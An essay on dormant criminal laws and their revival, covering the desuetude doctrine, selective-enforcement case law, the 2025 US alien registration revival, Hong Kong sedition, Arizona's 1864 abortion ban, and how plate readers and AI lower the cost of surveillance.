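No other American jurisdiction recognises desuetude as a defence to a criminal charge. The usual reason, given by a Maryland judge in 1829, is that declaring a statute obsolete is the same kind of power as making a new one, and courts have neither power. The defence would also be hard to apply, because judges would have to decide how many years of disuse were enough and how many people had to break the law. Nobody could be sure that a statute was no longer in force until a court had ruled on it.

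Bickel argued that the legislature has already lost control when a prosecutor revives a law that the public has abandoned, because the prosecutor is in effect deciding what counts as a crime. A judge who dismisses the charge returns that decision to the legislature, which can still pass the law again.

Joel Johnson, a law professor at Pepperdine University, has tried to give judges a more familiar task. He uses the term "dead crimes" for offences that people openly commit, that have long gone unenforced and that no longer reflect what most people think. He proposes a two-step test based on the constitutional right to due process.

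Under the first test, a defendant must show that officials have not *meaningfully* enforced the law for some time while people openly broke it. Johnson counts only prosecutions that pursue the offence for its own sake. Stops and searches do not qualify, and neither does a fornication charge that a prosecutor adds to a rape charge in case the jury doubts the evidence of force. The period without meaningful enforcement can be short if customs have changed quickly. The test is therefore broader than the older doctrine, under which a few opportunistic prosecutions might be enough to keep a law enforceable.

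The burden then moves to the state, which must identify a substantial interest behind the law and prove that the law directly advances that interest. Courts already apply this standard, called intermediate scrutiny, to laws that treat men and women differently. Johnson thinks a fornication ban would fail. A state might claim that the ban limits sexually transmitted disease, but it probably couldn't prove this, and health education would be a less burdensome way to pursue that aim. A ban on possessing small amounts of marijuana would be a closer case and depend on local evidence.

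Johnson also argues that the acts in *Thompson* would survive, because even a rarely enforced ban on discrimination sends restaurant owners a clear message. This is the weakest part of his proposal. Washington's restaurants had disregarded that message for decades. A state defending its fornication ban could make the same claim, but Johnson would require proof. The better explanation for the different results is that ending racial exclusion matters more than discouraging sex outside marriage. Most people would agree, but opponents of desuetude want to leave such judgements to legislatures. Some scholars would avoid the problem by having legislatures enact a desuetude defence.

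### Side effects of unused laws

A law can affect people even if prosecutors never charge anyone under it. American police need probable cause to believe that someone has committed an offence before they make an arrest, but almost any offence will do, even a very minor one. They may then search the person, and their real motive generally does not matter under the constitutional rules on searches. Every unused offence therefore gives police another possible reason to stop someone, and the more people ignore the law, the more people police can stop for breaking it.

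Johnson gives the example of Susan Kail, whom an Illinois police officer arrested for riding a bicycle without a bell. The officer admitted stopping her on suspicion of prostitution. A search turned up drugs, and prosecutors charged her with a drug offence and ignored the missing bell. In 2018 a New Jersey officer used a century-old bell law to stop a Black cyclist who seemed to be acting "suspiciously".

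Civil courts have also relied on unused laws. In 1979 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a decision to take custody of three children from their divorced mother because she was living with a man she had not married, which violated the state's fornication law. The last recorded successful prosecution under that law had been in 1916. Other courts have cited bans on fornication, adultery or cohabitation in denying people insurance payments, tax exemptions and protection from housing discrimination. In one federal case, prosecutors defended removing potential jurors who had broken a cohabitation law by saying they wanted jurors who obeyed the law. But a Massachusetts court refused in 1981 to hold such violations against a parent, reasoning that a wholly ignored criminal statute was in practice no statute.

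These consequences can fall on someone who has never had a criminal trial. They also weaken the claim in *Poe* that an unenforced law is harmless.

### Proving unlawful selection

Kail won her case because the police department had an explicit policy of strictly enforcing every law against suspected prostitutes. An Illinois appeals court found that the policy had no rational connection with bicycle safety and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Johnson thinks a slightly subtler department would probably have won. Most people who say officials singled them out have no written policy to cite and must prove the selection another way.

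The classic successful claim of selective enforcement is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the board of supervisors. The board refused all of the roughly 200 Chinese owners who applied and approved all but one of about 80 other applicants. Yick Wo, who had run a laundry for 22 years, kept operating without permission and went to jail. The Supreme Court ordered his release, holding that a law that is fair on its face becomes unconstitutional if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The evidence was unusually strong because a single board had made every decision and the applicants differed in little except their origin.

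The draft registration cases of the 1980s were much harder. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter ordered men aged 18 to 20 to register for possible military service. By mid-1982 about 8.3 million had registered and about 674,000 had not, according to official estimates in Education Week (1984), though defence lawyers put the number of non-registrants as high as a million. The government at first used what it called passive enforcement, acting only against men who reported themselves or were reported by others. David Wayte had written to officials, including the president, to say that he would not register. In October 1981 a federal prosecutor sent him a letter urging him to register or face possible prosecution, and in early 1982 the government offered all non-registrants a grace period. Wayte still refused, and a grand jury indicted him.

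The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the government had indicted 18 men by March 1985. That is about one in 37,000 of the 674,000 non-registrants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had noted earlier in *United States v. Wayte* that all the men prosecuted by then had been vocal about refusing to register, and the government did not dispute it. Chance could not plausibly explain this. If one non-registrant in a hundred had spoken out, the probability that ten men drawn at random would all be outspoken is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

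Wayte lost anyway at the U.S. Supreme Court. *Wayte v. United States* (1985) requires a defendant to prove that the enforcement policy had both a discriminatory effect, meaning that officials treated similar people differently, and a discriminatory purpose. To judge the effect, the Court looked at the men who had come to the government's attention, many of whom had reported themselves and never faced charges, rather than the hundreds of thousands of silent men whom the government had not identified. Whether a man had spoken out or been reported by a neighbour, he could avoid prosecution by registering after a warning and risked it if he kept refusing.

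To show discriminatory purpose, Wayte argued that officials knew their system would catch mainly outspoken objectors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this knowledge was not enough. Officials had to have chosen the policy at least partly *because* it would punish protest, not merely in spite of that effect. The Court also rejected a separate free speech claim, partly because it accepted that passive enforcement used prosecutors' time efficiently.

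The ruling was defensible for a new programme that had no easy way to find silent offenders. The government later replaced passive enforcement with a system that sought out non-registrants whether or not they had spoken up. By March 1985 about 1.2% of the men required to register (166,000 of 13.9 million) had failed to do so, down from about 7.5% in 1982. A handful of indictments may have contributed to this fall, though Congress had also made registration a condition of federal student aid. The ruling is still worrying, because an agency that waits for offenders to identify themselves will mostly catch people who speak out, and under *Wayte* it can do so knowingly.

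Wayte had also asked for government documents about how officials designed the policy. The trial judge ordered the government to produce them and dismissed the charge when it refused. The Supreme Court left open whether Wayte had a right to see them, as another appeals court noted in *United States v. Kerley*.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), several Black men facing federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles argued that prosecutors had selected them by race. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 cases of this type that the local federal defender's office had closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to list similar cases from the previous three years and explain how they chose which to bring. They refused, and the judge dismissed the charges. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal by eight votes to one. It held that before defendants can demand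 the government's files, they must produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race but did not. The 24 cases did not meet this standard because they did not show that federal prosecutors had passed over any white crack dealers.

The Court set such a high standard because prosecutors would spend a great deal of time explaining their choices if any defendant could demand it, and they might have to reveal their enforcement strategy. But the best evidence of whom they chose not to prosecute, if it exists, is usually in their own files, so a defendant needs evidence of selective prosecution to get access to the files most likely to contain it.

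The first half of the test should be easier to meet when the law is dormant. If thousands of people openly break a law and prosecutors charge one of them, uncharged violators are easy to find. The prosecutor can still claim that the defendant's case was more serious or was the one that came to light. The defendant must also prove a forbidden purpose, such as punishing a particular race or political view. In 1960 Alabama tried Martin Luther King Jr. for perjury on his state income tax returns. Johnson notes that King was the first person the state had ever charged under that statute, and that the prosecution was part of the governor's resistance to the civil rights movement. King went free because an all-white jury acquitted him.

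## How governments have brought unused laws back into use

In 2025 the US government began to enforce a duty on non-citizens to register, which Congress had enacted in 1940 and officials had mostly ignored since the Second World War. Under *Thompson*, the government needed no new legislation to do this. It did need a presidential order and a new form, both of which it had within three months. It also has to prove what each defendant knew, and has had more trouble doing so.

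### A duty with no form

Congress passed the Alien Registration Act in June 1940, amid fears of foreign agents and subversives. (In American law, an "alien" is anyone who is not a US citizen or national.) The Act required non-citizens aged 14 or over who stayed 30 days or longer to register and give their fingerprints at a post office. Nearly five million people did so in the first four months. Anyone who wilfully failed to register could be jailed for up to six months.

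Officials later dismantled the registration system, although Congress kept the duty to register. Magistrate Judge Michael North traced the steps in *Order & Reasons*, a May 2025 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. In 1944 the immigration service closed the division that ran universal registration and moved the work from post offices to ports of entry and its own offices. In 1950 it withdrew the general registration receipt and relied instead on forms it already used for people with legal status. From then on, someone who had crossed the border unlawfully had a duty to register but no form to use. Congress still re-enacted the duty in 1952 and added a rule that adults must carry proof of registration at all times.

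The government once revived registration for a narrower group. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required noncitizen men and boys aged 16 and over from 25 countries, all but one of them mostly Arab or Muslim, to register. According to ABC News' *Judge allows requirement that everyone in the US illegally must register*, the programme led to no terrorism convictions but put more than 13,000 people into deportation proceedings. The government suspended it in 2011 and abolished it in 2016.

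The Congressional Research Service's *Alien Registration Requirements* (2026) notes that prosecutions under the general duty to register were rare throughout. The duty was therefore a dormant law, but an unusual one, because most of the people who broke it had no official way to comply, whereas people who broke New York's adultery ban could have obeyed it.

### The new form and the first charges

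On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on immigration. Section 7 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to publicise the duty to register, ensure that people complied, and treat non-compliance as a priority for civil and criminal enforcement. The department reviewed its regulations and found that people who had entered without inspection had no form to use. It announced a new registration process on 25 February and published a rule creating the form on 12 March. The rule took effect on 11 April.

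To register, a person opens an account on a government website and completes a free form, which the department estimates takes about two and a half hours. Most people aged 14 or over must then give fingerprints at an appointment. After that, the system generates a certificate for them to download, which adults must carry.

DHS first estimated that 2.2 to 3.2 million people might need to use the form. Its final rule, *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026), raised the estimate to between 2.9 and 3.5 million, partly because the first estimate had left out about 500,000 Canadians who arrive by land each year and stay for 30 days or more. Most of the other people who might need the form had entered the country without inspection and had no later contact with immigration officials that would count as registration.

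Immigration agents reportedly had orders from the first day to check whether people had registered and refer those who had not for prosecution. About a week later, the Arizona Republic reported that federal prosecutors had charged Eduardo Prado Flores. Magistrate Judge Deborah Fine told the prosecutors she had "concerns about putting my signature on this" if they had no more evidence. By the end of May, the Washington Post had found dozens of people charged around the country. More than a dozen had pleaded guilty, but judges had dismissed or prosecutors had withdrawn at least six contested cases. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *2025.01.20 EO 14159*, a timeline of the policy, records all these reports.

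### Five dismissals in Louisiana

North's ruling gives the fullest account of why some of these prosecutions failed. Prosecutors in New Orleans had charged five people with wilfully failing to register. All five were plainly required to register, and North considered only whether there was probable cause to believe that their failure was wilful.

The government admitted it had no evidence that the defendants knew about the registration law. It argued that it did not need any, because a person who enters the country illegally and does not tell immigration officials has already acted willfully. North replied that this reading would make everyone in the defendants' position a criminal on their thirty-first day in the country, and the word "willfully" would add nothing to the statute. Illegal entry was a separate federal crime, and prosecutors had not charged any of the five with it.

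The debates of 1940 supported North's reading. Senator Richard Russell, who wanted to deport people who deliberately refused to register, told the Senate that the law would not punish a man who failed to apply because he did not know he had to. Other members of Congress made similar remarks. North concluded that a defendant must have known of the duty and meant to avoid it.

North also found that the five could not have complied before 11 April 2025, even if they had known about the law. The government suggested that they could have used one of its existing forms or gone to an immigration officer. North answered that those forms were for people in different circumstances and doubted that a visit to an officer would count. In any case, only someone who already knew about the duty would have thought to try either.

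North dismissed the charges on 19 May without prejudice, so prosecutors could bring them again, and the government appealed two of the dismissals. The ruling gave the defendants much of the protection that supporters of desuetude want for people unaware of an old law, but only because Congress had included the word "willfully" in 1940. The next offence in the same statute, failing to report a change of address, has no such requirement, so a non-citizen who had never heard of that rule could still be guilty of breaking it.

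The protection will also weaken over time. North noted that the earlier lack of a form might matter less in future cases. The government could also prove knowledge by warning people individually before charging them, as prosecutors did with David Wayte after he refused to register for the draft.

### The challenge to the rule

Four groups that represent immigrants and farm workers sued on 31 March 2025 to stop the rule. They argued that the department should have published a proposal and considered public comments before creating a system that exposed millions of people to prosecution. They did not challenge the duty itself.

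On 10 April, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to block the rule, finding that the groups had not shown enough harm to themselves or their members to bring the case. In June he accepted that this finding was wrong but again refused to block the rule, because the groups had not shown that the harm would be irreparable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. A federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the rule in August and heard the appeal in December. The Congressional Research Service noted that the appeal was still pending in early August 2026.

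The government mainly argues that Congress created the duty and its penalties, and that the department has only given people another way to comply. The department says past inaction makes no difference because "a historical practice itself does not inform what the law requires", which is essentially the answer Douglas gave in *Thompson*. The department also calls the rule procedural, and federal agencies do not have to invite comments before issuing procedural rules.

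Another argument is fairness. Arthur (2025), in *D.C. Circuit Won’t Block Trump Alien Registration Requirements*, pointed out that for 80 years only people who had followed the immigration rules had to register. He compared this to applying the drug laws only to licensed doctors and pharmacists.

The appeals judges seemed to accept much of the government's case at the hearing, according to States Newsroom's *Judges hear case on requiring immigrants without legal status to register* (2025). Judge Gregory Katsas thought it fairer to describe the government as ending a long policy of not enforcing a rule that already covered all non-citizens. But this doesn't settle whether the department should have taken comments first. If North was right, the form made it realistically possible to convict millions of people, which is a large effect for a procedural change.

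The department took comments after publishing the rule and received 4,198 by the April deadline. Most were opposed, but the department kept the new form in place. In a comment on the final rule, the ILRC (2026), a legal centre for immigrants, objected that the form had been online since at least 25 February 2025, before any official notice.

The judges were more troubled by the questions on the form. Registration under the 1940 law has always included questions about a person's police and criminal record, but the new form also includes questions about crimes that never led to a charge. Judge Patricia Millett said this required people "to confess to things that no government authority is aware of", which could violate the constitutional right against self-incrimination. A person who crossed the border unlawfully must also state when and where they entered. The department says its immigration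 enforcement agencies can use registration records, so they could use a truthful answer to help deport the person who gave it. Anyone who stays silent instead risks prosecution for failing to register.

A ruling against the question about uncharged crimes might change little, because the department could delete that question and keep the rest of the form. The question about entry would be harder to remove, since Congress requires the form to include it.

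Millett also objected that the form was available only online and in English. She asked whether the tax authorities could issue new tax forms in Ancient Biblical Greek without inviting comments, and the government's lawyer said they could. He would not say whether the government would penalise someone who failed to register because they could not understand English.

### How many people have faced charges?

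TRAC, a Syracuse University project that compiles federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions and eight convictions for registration offences in fiscal year 2026, up to March. These figures seem at first to conflict with *ICE uses Japanese American internment era law to prosecute immigrants in Alabama* (General, 2026), which found from court records that at least 27 people had faced charges for failing to register in Alabama alone in 2025.

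| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, as recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project | People charged nationwide with failing to register | 11 April to 31 May 2025 | Dozens |
| General | People charged in Alabama with failing to register | Calendar year 2025 | At least 27 |
| TRAC | Federal prosecutions under all of section 1306, which also covers address changes, false statements and counterfeiting | Fiscal year 2026, to March | 2 |
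| TRAC | Convictions under the same section | Fiscal year 2026, to March | 8 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the dates. Federal fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, so TRAC's figures leave out the wave of charges in spring 2025 and overlap with the Alabama count for only three months. TRAC lists more convictions than prosecutions, which suggests that several of the convictions came from cases opened in an earlier year.

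The way cases begin may explain more of it. Many of the Alabama cases started with an immigration agent writing a ticket, through a system that federal courts normally use for minor offences such as violations on federal land. The fines were often $200 or less, but immigration lawyers warned that paying meant admitting guilt and getting a criminal record. TRAC does not say whether its figures include cases that start this way. If they don't, TRAC could be missing a large share of the cases.

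Neither source gives a national total for the whole revival, but even if prosecutors had charged 300 people, that would be one in 10,000 of the roughly three million affected. In Alabama, prosecutors in the northern and middle districts brought all of the charges, although most of the state's immigration arrests reportedly take place in the southern district.

### Pressure to leave

With so few prosecutions, the revival must have had its main effect in some other way, if it had much effect at all. Perhaps it persuaded people to register. By 7 May 2026 the department had accepted 142,982 forms, 78,944 of them from Canadians. The remaining 64,000 or so amount to between 2% and 3% of the non-Canadians in the department's estimate. The estimate is a maximum, and some of those people have since left or registered in other ways, for example when the government began deportation proceedings against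 them. Even so, most of the people the order was aimed at seem not to have registered.

The government had another purpose for the policy, which the department announced as one of several tools to "track illegal aliens and compel them to leave the country voluntarily". Arthur, who supports the policy, wrote that people who do not want to identify themselves are free to leave, and that this is at least part of its purpose. A lawyer for the groups challenging the rule told the appeals court that the rule's only purpose was deportation.

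People without legal status already risked deportation. Under the registration rule, they also risked jail if they didn't register, while registering made deportation more likely. Leaving the country was the only way to avoid both risks. It is hard to say how many people left for this reason, because the government was also increasing immigration arrests at the time and the department has published no figures that separate the effects of the two policies.

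The Alabama cases also suggest that deportation mattered more than conviction. Immigration agents had often already detained the defendants, and they moved many of them to Louisiana while their cases were pending. Several missed their hearings in Alabama because they were in federal custody elsewhere, and the courts closed their cases. A federal official said that a closed case could mean the government had deported the defendant.

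The government has also enforced the revived law against people who live in the country legally. In October 2025 the Chicago Tribune reported that agents had given a permanent resident a $130 ticket for not carrying his papers. The department has since proposed to stop counting work permits as proof of registration, because some people can get one without giving fingerprints or all the required information. New permit holders who had not otherwise registered would have to do so separately. The civil rights group MALDEF (2026) objected that people had relied on the existing rule. If adopted, the new regulation would widen the practical reach of a criminal law without a vote in Congress.

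### Sedition in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's colonial sedition offence went unused for a similarly long time, more than fifty years. It covered saying or publishing words intended to stir up hatred or contempt for the government, and carried a maximum sentence of two years for a first offence. The British authorities had last used it against pro-Beijing newspapers during the riots of 1967.

Before Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997, legislators passed an amendment that would have required prosecutors of the offence to prove an intention to cause violence or public disorder. The government never brought the amendment into force, so the older, broader version remained law.

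Hong Kong police made the first sedition arrest of the revival in March 2020, over a district councillor's Facebook post about a police officer. That September, prosecutors charged Tam Tak-chi, an activist and former radio presenter, over slogans and speeches at street events. In 2022 a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison for seven counts of sedition and four other offences. Later that year, five speech therapists each received 19 months for publishing children's books in which sheep resisted wolves. The court read the sheep as Hong Kong's people and the wolves as the Chinese authorities. In 2024 two editors of the news site Stand News received prison sentences for sedition.

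By March 2024 police had arrested roughly 290 people in national security cases, including those for sedition and for newer crimes such as secession and subversion. There were few sedition cases by the standards of an ordinary offence, but a government can discourage criticism without charging every critic. Publishers could see from the speech therapists' case that even a picture book might be risky.

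The national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020 strictly limited bail. In December 2021 Hong Kong's highest court ruled that these limits also applied to the colonial-era offence of sedition, because it endangered national security. Defendants could therefore spend many months in jail awaiting trial for an offence that carried at most two years.

Hong Kong replaced its colonial-era sedition offence in March 2024 with a new version that carries up to seven years in prison, or ten if the offender worked with an outside force. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intention to incite violence. Chu Kai-pong received three months under the old law in January 2024 after wearing a shirt with a protest slogan at the airport. He wore a similar shirt that June, and a court sentenced him to 14 months under the new law.

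Hong Kong's legislature made the kind of fresh decision on old laws that Bickel wanted when it unanimously approved the tougher law. But the legislature had no opposition members after changes to the electoral system in 2021.

### Arizona's 1864 abortion ban

Arizona's first territorial legislature banned abortion in 1864, almost half a century before Arizona became a state. The law set a prison term of two to five years for anyone who provided an abortion, unless it was necessary to save the woman's life. A court blocked its enforcement in 1973, after the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion.

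In March 2022 Arizona passed a separate law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks and stated that it did not repeal the 1864 ban. Three months later the U.S. Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion, and the state's attorney general, Mark Brnovich, asked a court to lift the 1973 order.

The courts then had to decide whether the 1864 ban could be enforced alongside the 15-week law. A trial judge lifted the order in September 2022, but an appeals court ruled in December that doctors who complied with the 15-week law could not be prosecuted under the 1864 ban. On 9 April 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to two. The majority reasoned that the 15-week law had not created a right to abortion before 15 weeks, so with the federal right gone, nothing prevented enforcement of the 1864 ban.

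By then the state had a different attorney general, Kris Mayes, who said she would not prosecute anyone under the ban. Governor Katie Hobbs had already transferred abortion cases from county prosecutors to Mayes's office. The legislature repealed the ban in a close vote, and Hobbs signed the repeal on 2 May, 23 days after the ruling. Further court orders delayed enforcement until the repeal took effect in September.

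Nobody was prosecuted under the ban after 2022, but it still affected patients. Planned Parenthood's clinics in Arizona stopped providing abortions after the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling because they were unsure which law applied. They resumed some services that August, stopped again when the trial judge lifted the order in September, and restarted in October when the appeals court intervened.

### What each revival required

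Finding these three laws took almost no effort because they were already known. Arthur had written about the registration duty in 2018, Hong Kong's legislators had tried to narrow the sedition offence in 1997, and Arizona's legislators had referred to the 1864 ban in their 2022 law. The laws came back into use because officials now wanted to use them or because a court allowed them to.

The revival in Arizona depended on a change in constitutional law and a request to a court, and technology played no important part. In Hong Kong, technology helped police find some offenders. Social media posts leave a lasting record, and a hotline that police opened in 2020 received hundreds of thousands of tips about national security. But the speech therapists had published their books openly and Chu had worn his shirt in public, so police could have caught them using the methods of decades ago.

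Technology mattered most for registration. The government could put a form online without reopening thousands of post office counters, and registrants did much of the work. By May 2026 the department had spent an estimated $0.6 million on processing fingerprints, while registrants had borne about $21.3 million in costs, mostly the value of their time. Officers can also check the department's databases to see whether it has issued someone proof of registration.

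The paper system of 1940 registered nearly five million people in four months, while the online system received about 143,000 forms in its first 13 months. Most registrants in 1940 were legal residents with little to fear from giving the government their address. A better website would not have reassured people who expected the government to use their registration to deport them.

The online system might be more useful to prosecutors. Their main difficulty in Louisiana was proving that defendants knew about the duty, and a person who opens an account but never submits the form leaves some evidence that they knew.

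The three revivals also drew different political responses. In Arizona, the pressure that Bickel expected led to repeal within weeks. A 2025 bill to repeal the 1940 registration law was still in a congressional committee in August 2026. Arizona's ban threatened the state's voters and their doctors in an election year, whereas the people who must register under the 1940 law cannot vote in federal elections.

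## How cameras and tracking lower the cost of catching violators

The US government's online form registered only the people who chose to fill it in. To penalise the others, officials first had to find them, and finding violators has traditionally taken officers a lot of time. An officer can watch only one place at a time and often has to stop people to learn who they are.

Sensors save time both in detecting violations and in identifying violators. A camera can record a street all day, and police can look up a licence plate, phone number or face in a database to identify a person without stopping them. Few devices do both as well as a speed camera. A plate reader shows that a car was on a certain road at noon, which is rarely an offence, while an ordinary security camera may record a theft without helping police identify the thief.

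### What it costs to follow one person

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He reasoned that following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

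Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the cost of different methods of tracking a suspect. They began with the pay and benefits of an average FBI agent, about $131,000 a year for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. For each method, they added the cost of the agents' time, the running costs of any cars and the fees for any service.

Agents need about five cars to tail a suspect covertly, so that one is ready whichever way the suspect turns. If they hide a radio beeper in the suspect's car, two agents in one car can follow its signal from a few miles away. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and the subscription costs $40 a month. Phone companies charged police for a customer's location, at prices dating from 2009.

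| Method | Agents following the suspect | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a beeper | 2 | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | 0 | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location, T-Mobile | 0 | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location, AT&T | 0 | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location, Sprint | 0 | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

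Following a suspect with five cars for 28 days cost 770 times as much as tracking the suspect with a GPS device. A beeper saved far less, because two agents still had to drive after the suspect the whole time.

When the Supreme Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Bankston and Soltani calculated that it would need 15,000 agents to follow that many people covertly, more than the 13,785 it employed. This estimate is too low because it doesn't account for shifts. Keeping five agents on a suspect around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week, or about 17 agents working 50 hours each. For 3,000 suspects, the FBI would have needed roughly 50,000 agents.

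The essay proposed a rule of thumb for judges: if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Its authors admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. (The Supreme Court has since considered police use of phone location data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.)

These cost figures are now dated, and by design they exclude the price of equipment, which police can spread over many cases, and the time someone spends reviewing the results. Leaving out review time matters little for one suspect but would matter a lot for 3,000. GPS tracking also helps only when police already have a suspect, since somebody has to decide whose car gets the device.

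### Networks that record every car

Automated licence plate readers photograph every plate that passes, so police don't have to choose a suspect in advance. A network of them can reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks (Seets, 2026, *What We Know*). British engineers developed the technology in the 1970s for terrorism investigations. The leading American supplier, Flock Safety, was founded in 2017 and estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million police investigations in 2025.

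Flock's software reads the plate in each photograph, identifies the car's make, model, colour and other distinguishing details, and stores these with the time and place in a searchable database. An officer can enter a plate number to see where the cameras have recorded that car. An officer without one can describe a car in ordinary words, such as its colour or a bumper sticker, and search across thousands of jurisdictions at once, according to Fortune (2026). Searching by bumper sticker could help police after a hit-and-run, but it could also let them pick out drivers by their politics.

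In a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Flock said its more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities record 20 billion plate scans a month. There is no official count to check this against, but volunteers have mapped many of the cameras. One such map showed 133,607 plate readers in August 2026, about 110,000 of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* The map is probably incomplete, so its lower count of Flock cameras is consistent with the company's figure.

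The network costs little for the amount it records. Washington, D.C. agreed in December 2024 to pay $336,000 for 67 Flock cameras for a year, according to NOTUS's *D.C. Won't Say How It's Using Its Flock Cameras*. That is about $5,000 a camera, or 57 cents an hour, and the total is roughly the cost of two and a half of the FBI agents in the 2014 essay. Flock's figures work out to an average of about 167,000 scans per camera each month, so if Washington's price is typical, each scan costs about a quarter of a cent.

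Police can identify few violations from a list of cars and places alone. The network is most useful when they already have an offence or a person in mind, because it greatly reduces the work of searching. Flock is also expanding what its cameras record. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, reports that the company has announced live video and 15-second clips for police, along with AI tools to search the footage.

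### Searches about protests and an abortion

Police who search Flock's database have to type a reason, and the system logs it. The digital rights group EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Often the only reason an officer gave was the word "protest".

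Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 such searches. In Tempe, Arizona, officers looking for a car after one of the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration apparently searched 425 camera networks for any red vehicle recorded within a certain period. Three agencies ran dozens of searches aimed at Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience at factory farms.

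Hundreds of searches are a tiny share of 12 million, and some had good reasons. In Wichita, Kansas, an officer ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to harm people during protests. But the count includes only searches in which an officer mentioned a protest or used a related term. About 20% of the searches EFF reviewed gave a vague reason such as "investigation", and nobody can tell from the log what those were about.

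In one case, a motorist raised his middle finger in protest at Border Patrol vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. An officer searched the network for his plate seven times, and prosecutors charged him in federal court. If he did force the vehicle to brake, that was dangerous, and police might well have pursued any driver who did it. The log doesn't show whether they would have tried as hard without the gesture.

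The best-documented abortion search took place in Johnson County, Texas, in May 2025. A man told sheriff's deputies that his partner had ended her pregnancy with pills about two weeks earlier. A sergeant found the woman's address in a commercial database, identified her car and searched for its license plate. He first searched the previous week's records from 17,684 cameras, then a month of records from 83,345 cameras, including some in Illinois and Washington, states that protect access to abortion. He gave the reason for both searches as "had an abortion, search for female".

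The sheriff said his deputies were only worried about the woman's safety, and Flock said they were looking for a missing person. The sergeant wrote nearly a month later that he had feared the man had hurt her and her children. But records EFF obtained show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of the fetus, collected evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors told them Texas law did not allow it. A week after the search, the woman came to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. Prosecutors later charged him over the assault.

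The deputies had evidence of what the woman had done, knew who she was and could trace her car across much of the country. The case went no further because no statute let prosecutors charge her. In a state with a law that punished women for ending their own pregnancies, even one unused for decades, the same search could have led to an arrest.

Officers have also used plate readers for personal reasons. The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with misuse or accused of it, including stalking women. One officer, arrested in August 2026, had run more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car over nearly two years, according to Fortune. A department that can miss 700 searches for the same car is unlikely to have audits that catch an officer who looks up a protester once.

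These cases have had political and commercial consequences. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate or ban plate readers. In August 2026, Flock began letting cities block outside searches tied to immigration (Fortune, 2026). In December, the company said it was cutting nearly 400 jobs after growing more slowly than expected, and promised further safeguards, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

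### Could AI read every camera?

Plate readers record cars, but most violations involve something a person does. An ordinary security camera may record the act, but somebody has to watch the footage. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI is about to remove the need for a human viewer. He was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance.

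Patel estimated that AI could read every security camera in the United States for about $30 billion a year. He assumed that there are 100 million cameras, that a model examines one frame from each every ten seconds, and that each frame amounts to 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and price what a model processes. He took a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which he said would buy a pretty good open-source model. The calculation runs as follows:

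- A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies 3,153,600 frames.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, that makes about 3.15 billion tokens per camera.
- At 10 cents per million tokens, reading one camera for a year costs about $315.
- Reading 100 million cameras costs about $31.5 billion.

Paying FBI agents $50 an hour to watch one camera continuously for a year would cost $438,000, almost 1,400 times as much as using the model. Human watchers could be paid less and look at several screens each, but they would still cost far more than the model. Bankston and Soltani had left out the cost of reviewing the results, which is the cost that AI reduces most.

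The total is less reliable, because a government could not easily access 100 million cameras. Many belong to households and shops, and some store their footage on site. Police can still get footage from some of them. *Surveillance Deputies* (2023), a study of how ordinary people watch others on the state's behalf, notes that the state regularly seeks data from devices such as Ring doorbells. A Flock training session on monitoring protests showed a dashboard with live feeds from cameras inside businesses and government buildings, according to 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters*. But police usually have to request such footage, buy it or sign an agreement to get it, and Patel's estimate includes none of that cost. It also leaves out the cost of sending and storing the video and of generating the model's text about each frame.

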